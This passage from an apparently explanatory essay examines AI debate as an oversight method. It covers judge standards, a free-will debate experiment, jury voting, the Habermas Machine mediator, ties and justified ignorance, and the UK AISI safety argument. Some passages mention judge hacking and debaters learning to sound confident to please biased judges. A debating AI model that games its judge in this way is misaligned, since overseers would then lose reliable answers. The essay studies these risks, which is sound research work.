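The city could instead tell the judge which values to use. Suppose a national law requires cities to keep any speed limit that adds less than 18,000 hours of driving for each injury it prevents. A judge who would personally accept only 5,000 hours can still see that the law requires the city to keep this limit. The debaters are then arguing about what a document implies, and they can quote it to the judge, as debaters did with the hidden stories. A developer could likewise give the judge a written list of principles.

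Few laws are this precise. If the law says only that a limit must not delay traffic "unreasonably", both residents can quote it and still disagree about what is unreasonable. If the law gives a number, the resident who loses can campaign for a different one. The residents are then disputing how to interpret the standard or what it should be.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, tested how much the standard matters. In a defeasible domain, better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Two AI debaters argued about whether free will exists, one as an empiricist, who relies on observation, and the other as a supernaturalist, who believes in a non-physical soul. They challenged each other's claims over five rounds, and a third AI system, the adjudicator, ruled on each challenge and reply.

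The adjudicator scored each side between 0 and 1 on logic and on ethics, then combined the two scores using weights the researchers had chosen. A side won the exchange if its combined score was ahead by a set margin. Otherwise, the exchange was unresolved.

For example, suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.3 and 0.7, and the margin needed to win is 0.2. If only logic counts, the challenger wins by 0.5. If only ethics counts, the defender wins by 0.3. If the two count equally, the challenger leads by 0.6 to 0.5, which is too close to decide.

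Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates under each of three standards. The ethical standard was deontological, meaning that arguments were judged by duties and moral rules.

| What counted | Debates the empiricist won | Debates the supernaturalist won | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

(The last row adds up to eleven, presumably because one debate was a tie.)

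The supernaturalist made much the same general arguments whether only logic or only ethics counted. It lost exchanges about the soul on logic because it had no experimental evidence, but it did well on ethics by arguing that people can't be morally responsible without free will.

The reversal is less dramatic than the number of wins suggests. Both debaters mostly argued about logic, so an adjudicator that scored only ethics usually had no basis for choosing between them. About 13 of the roughly 50 exchanges in each debate decided the winner. The debaters also finished equally confident in their positions. OpenAI's o4-mini played every part, so we don't know whether human judges would apply the standards as strictly.

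The example also shows that a standard can be wrong for the question. Many people think that free will either exists or doesn't, and that our need to hold people responsible can't settle which. They would say the ethics-only adjudicator answered a different question. Giovannelli and Kent accept that their adjudicator finds only the position easiest to defend under a given standard, though they call this a proxy for truth.

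Even a fixed standard leaves room for interpretation. In one exchange, the supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. The empiricist replied that we hold corporations responsible without thinking they have free will. The supernaturalist answered that it had been referring to the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame. The adjudicator ruled against this answer because the original claim hadn't mentioned deserving blame. Giovannelli and Kent think the clarification was correct but came too late. Another judge applying the same rules of logic might have allowed it.

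Stating a standard also doesn't remove the values a model learned in training. Giovannelli and Kent warn that giving ethics a weight of zero stops it from directly affecting the score, but the model's own values may still affect how it scores logic. The main benefit of stating a standard is that people can see which one the judge was supposed to apply and can rerun the debate with a different one.

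### Adding more judges

If one judge's values shouldn't decide the matter, a natural alternative is to have several judges vote. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the judges make mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

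If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. The questions on which Carro and colleagues tried weighted voting had one, and the hope that a jury will resist judge hacking also assumes one. Now suppose that everyone in a large city agrees about what the limit does, but 60% would keep it and 40% would drop it. If we pick 101 residents at random as judges, there is again about a 98% chance that most of them will vote to keep the limit. But this is only the chance that the jury votes as most of the city would, not the chance that it is right.

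A vote like this is still useful because a city may want to do what most of its residents prefer, and a jury that has followed a debate can show what residents would prefer if they knew the facts. But the vote measures only preferences, and a larger jury would just measure them more precisely.

Real judges may disagree about the facts and the values at once, and the result can then depend on what they vote on. Consider three judges:

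| Judge | Injuries the limit prevented | Hours accepted per injury | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ten | 20,000 | Keep |
| Second | Ten | 5,000 | Drop |
| Third | Five | 20,000 | Drop |

If they vote on the limit itself, they drop it two to one. But two of the three think it prevented ten injuries, and two of the three would accept 20,000 hours per injury prevented. If they vote on those questions separately, the city should keep the limit, because ten injuries prevented works out to about 12,200 hours each, which is below 20,000. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

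Separate votes seem better to me for a city that uses debate. The judges can hear a debate about injuries and vote on the number, and Condorcet's theorem may apply to that vote. The city can then ask about hours as a question of preference, and it can ask far more people than could sit through a debate. The drawback is that the city may adopt a policy that most of its judges voted against.

### Looking for a statement that people can accept

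A mediator looks for something both sides can accept, whereas a vote leaves one side the loser. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

The machine worked with groups of about five people. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The machine used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The group then ranked the best drafts and privately criticised the winner, and the machine used the criticisms to write new statements.

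Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse. Their method isn't AI debate, because nobody argued for an assigned side and no judge picked a winner.

In one experiment, 75 people acted as mediators and wrote statements that competed with the machine's. They had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

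The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a group split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as they would if one person in every five groups moved to the majority side. In groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator, the average score didn't change.

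Many people seem to have accepted a statement without changing their minds. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and hadn't changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

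Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it reports their disagreement fairly. Such a statement may be a good basis for further negotiation, but it doesn't decide anything. Both residents in our city could endorse "We should reduce injuries without causing unreasonable delays", and the council still wouldn't know which signs to put up. The machine also couldn't check facts, so a group could find common ground in a false belief they shared.

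The machine also needed a rule for combining preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the machine, describes rules that the machine's developers tried in an earlier system. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5. A utilitarian rule adds up the ratings and chooses the first statement, by 37 to 33. A rule inspired by Rawls counts only the least satisfied person's rating and chooses the second, by 5 to 1. Both rules assume that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and people can gain by exaggerating their ratings, which is a reason to use rankings instead. The paper also warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election might give them votes they would not have cast.

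The assembly met in 2023, and the machine used Chinchilla, a model that is now several generations old. Much of the later work is about whether people should want such a machine and whether they would use it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), another study found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was running it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics don't take part, the machine will find a statement that only the others can accept.

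*Habermolt* (2026) starts from a different problem. People have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops, so the paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would let more people take part, but a person who never reads the discussion can't be persuaded by it, and has to trust that the representative knows what they value.

Debaters could help a mediator without replacing one. For example, two debaters could argue about which of two statements more residents would accept. Although this question is about people's values, it is factual, and the city can check the answer with a survey. Each debater would have a reason to point out who would object to the other's statement.

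### Concluding that there is no single answer

In the original design, a debater can admit ignorance instead of defending an answer. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward this when the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. If Bob named an advantage of Bali, she could respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali for which Alaska has no such counterpart.

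They also give an example from games, where the rule is easier to apply. Suppose a debate may last only 100 moves and the question is who would win a certain game. Alice says the game will take too long to settle. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Alice was wrong if Bob wins within 100 moves; otherwise, her claim of ignorance is justified.

We can adapt this to the speed limit. Alice says that the answer depends on how much an injury matters, and supports this by describing two reasonable people who agree on the facts but reach opposite verdicts. Bob can win by showing that both should reach the same verdict, for instance because the delay is much shorter than everyone thought. He can also win by showing that one of them contradicts himself. If he can do neither, the judge tells the city that the question has no single answer because it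 depends on how much an injury matters.

A debater could give this answer to almost any practical question, because someone's values could change the verdict. A few people might even think that injuries are good for us. If Alice can always win by mentioning such people, nobody will learn anything from debate. The judge therefore has to decide which values are reasonable enough to count, and people with different values may disagree about that too.

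Debaters might also plead ignorance too rarely, which Irving and colleagues thought would be harder to detect. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But if Alice gave a definite answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out, developers might not notice.

AI judges may be too quick to pick a side. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. They asked five language models to answer the questions directly, and then to judge debates about them. The models could call a question debatable when answering and declare a tie when judging. On controversial public questions, neutral verdicts were 35 to 75 percentage points less common than neutral answers, depending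 on the model.

The share of debates that ended in a tie depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Across all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates, whichever model was debating, while the smaller Llama model did so in 62–65%. A developer who wanted more questions to end without an answer could change only the judge.

Radharapu and colleagues didn't test justified ignorance, because both debaters had instructions never to concede and nobody argued that the question had no single answer. The models are also at least two years old. But the results suggest that letting a judge declare a tie isn't enough. Letting a debater win by arguing for a tie might work better.

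A tie can also mean several things. The judge may think that the question has no answer or that both sides argued equally well. An exchange may also be irrelevant to the standard, as in the debates about free will, where most exchanges under the ethics-only standard were unresolved because they had nothing to do with ethics. The city should ask its judge to give the reason for each tie.

### Waiting instead of deciding

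When a judge finds that a question depends on values, the AI system still has to decide what to do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that it can usually fall back on inaction while people gather more data or deliberate further. They think inaction is usually safe because it leaves us where we would have been without a powerful AI system. They admit that this doesn't always work, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to quickly steer left or right around an obstacle.

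One reply is that inaction also favours one side. The lower limit is already in force in our city, so waiting gives its supporter what she wants, and drivers keep losing about 122,000 hours a year. If the council had waited before introducing the limit, the limit's opponent would have got what he wanted, and up to ten more people would have been injured each year. The two residents disagree about which outcome is worse, so they will also disagree about whether it is safe to wait.

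Further deliberation can take a long time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States redesigned its system for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Patients, doctors and the public took part, and many of them praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The delay affected people who needed a kidney during that time as much as a decision would have.

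This reply is strongest when the AI system has the power to act. If the system only gives advice, it can decline to recommend a limit without stopping the council from choosing one. The council might even decide better if it knows the system found no answer. Irving and Askell were mainly worried about catastrophic mistakes, and it is reasonable to postpone an action that might be catastrophic and can't be undone, but a speed limit is easy to undo. The council could keep the limit for another year, measure the delay properly and set a date for a final vote, so that neither side wins permanently just because nobody decided.

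### Who chooses the judge?

A judge may have to interpret a law, decide which values are reasonable, or decide when to give up on an answer. Developers who use debate to train a system usually choose the judge.

The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues depends on that choice. UK AISI, the government institute where they developed it, published a version that lists "good human input" among its key assumptions. Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in training, so people's judgements can't be too biased and the model must imitate them accurately. Random mistakes, such as occasionally misreading an argument, matter less because they should cancel out over many debates. But if judges always prefer a confident tone, training will teach debaters to sound confident.

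A difference in values is neither random error nor bias. The judge who accepts only 5,000 hours per injury will vote the same way every time, so his votes won't cancel out, and we can't call them biased without knowing the correct number of hours. UK AISI avoids this problem by leaving out value judgements and imagining a system that answers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research.

It may be hard to keep disputes over values out. The system is also supposed to help developers prioritise research. Two researchers could agree on how long each project would take and how likely it was to succeed, but still rank the projects differently because they care about different results.

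UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish, even when no value judgements are involved. It suggests giving judges better tools and finding "the right number and type of judges". In mathematics, developers can look for suitable judges by testing candidates on problems with known answers. A similar test could show who is good at estimating how many injuries a speed limit prevents, but not who puts the right value on preventing an injury.

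UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. On a factual question, this might remove a misleading argument. But in the dispute about the road, a debater might want to block the claim that a minute is too short to matter, and the judge would then lose one side's main reason for keeping the limit.

In the safety argument, a model may imitate the average of several people's judgements, but the result still depends on who the judges are. Our two judges accept an average of 12,500 hours per injury, so the model would keep a limit that takes about 12,200. If the developers added another judge who accepts 5,000 hours, the average would fall to 10,000 and the model would drop the limit.

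The city could take this choice away from the developers by selecting judges at random from its residents, as Tessler and colleagues did for their assembly. This wouldn't make the verdict true, but the losing side would have had the same chance as everyone else of being on the panel. The city would still have to decide who enters the lottery. Many of the people delayed on the road may live in other towns, and they would probably want a vote. Holding a debate about whether to include them would raise the same problem, because the city would first have to choose a judge for it.
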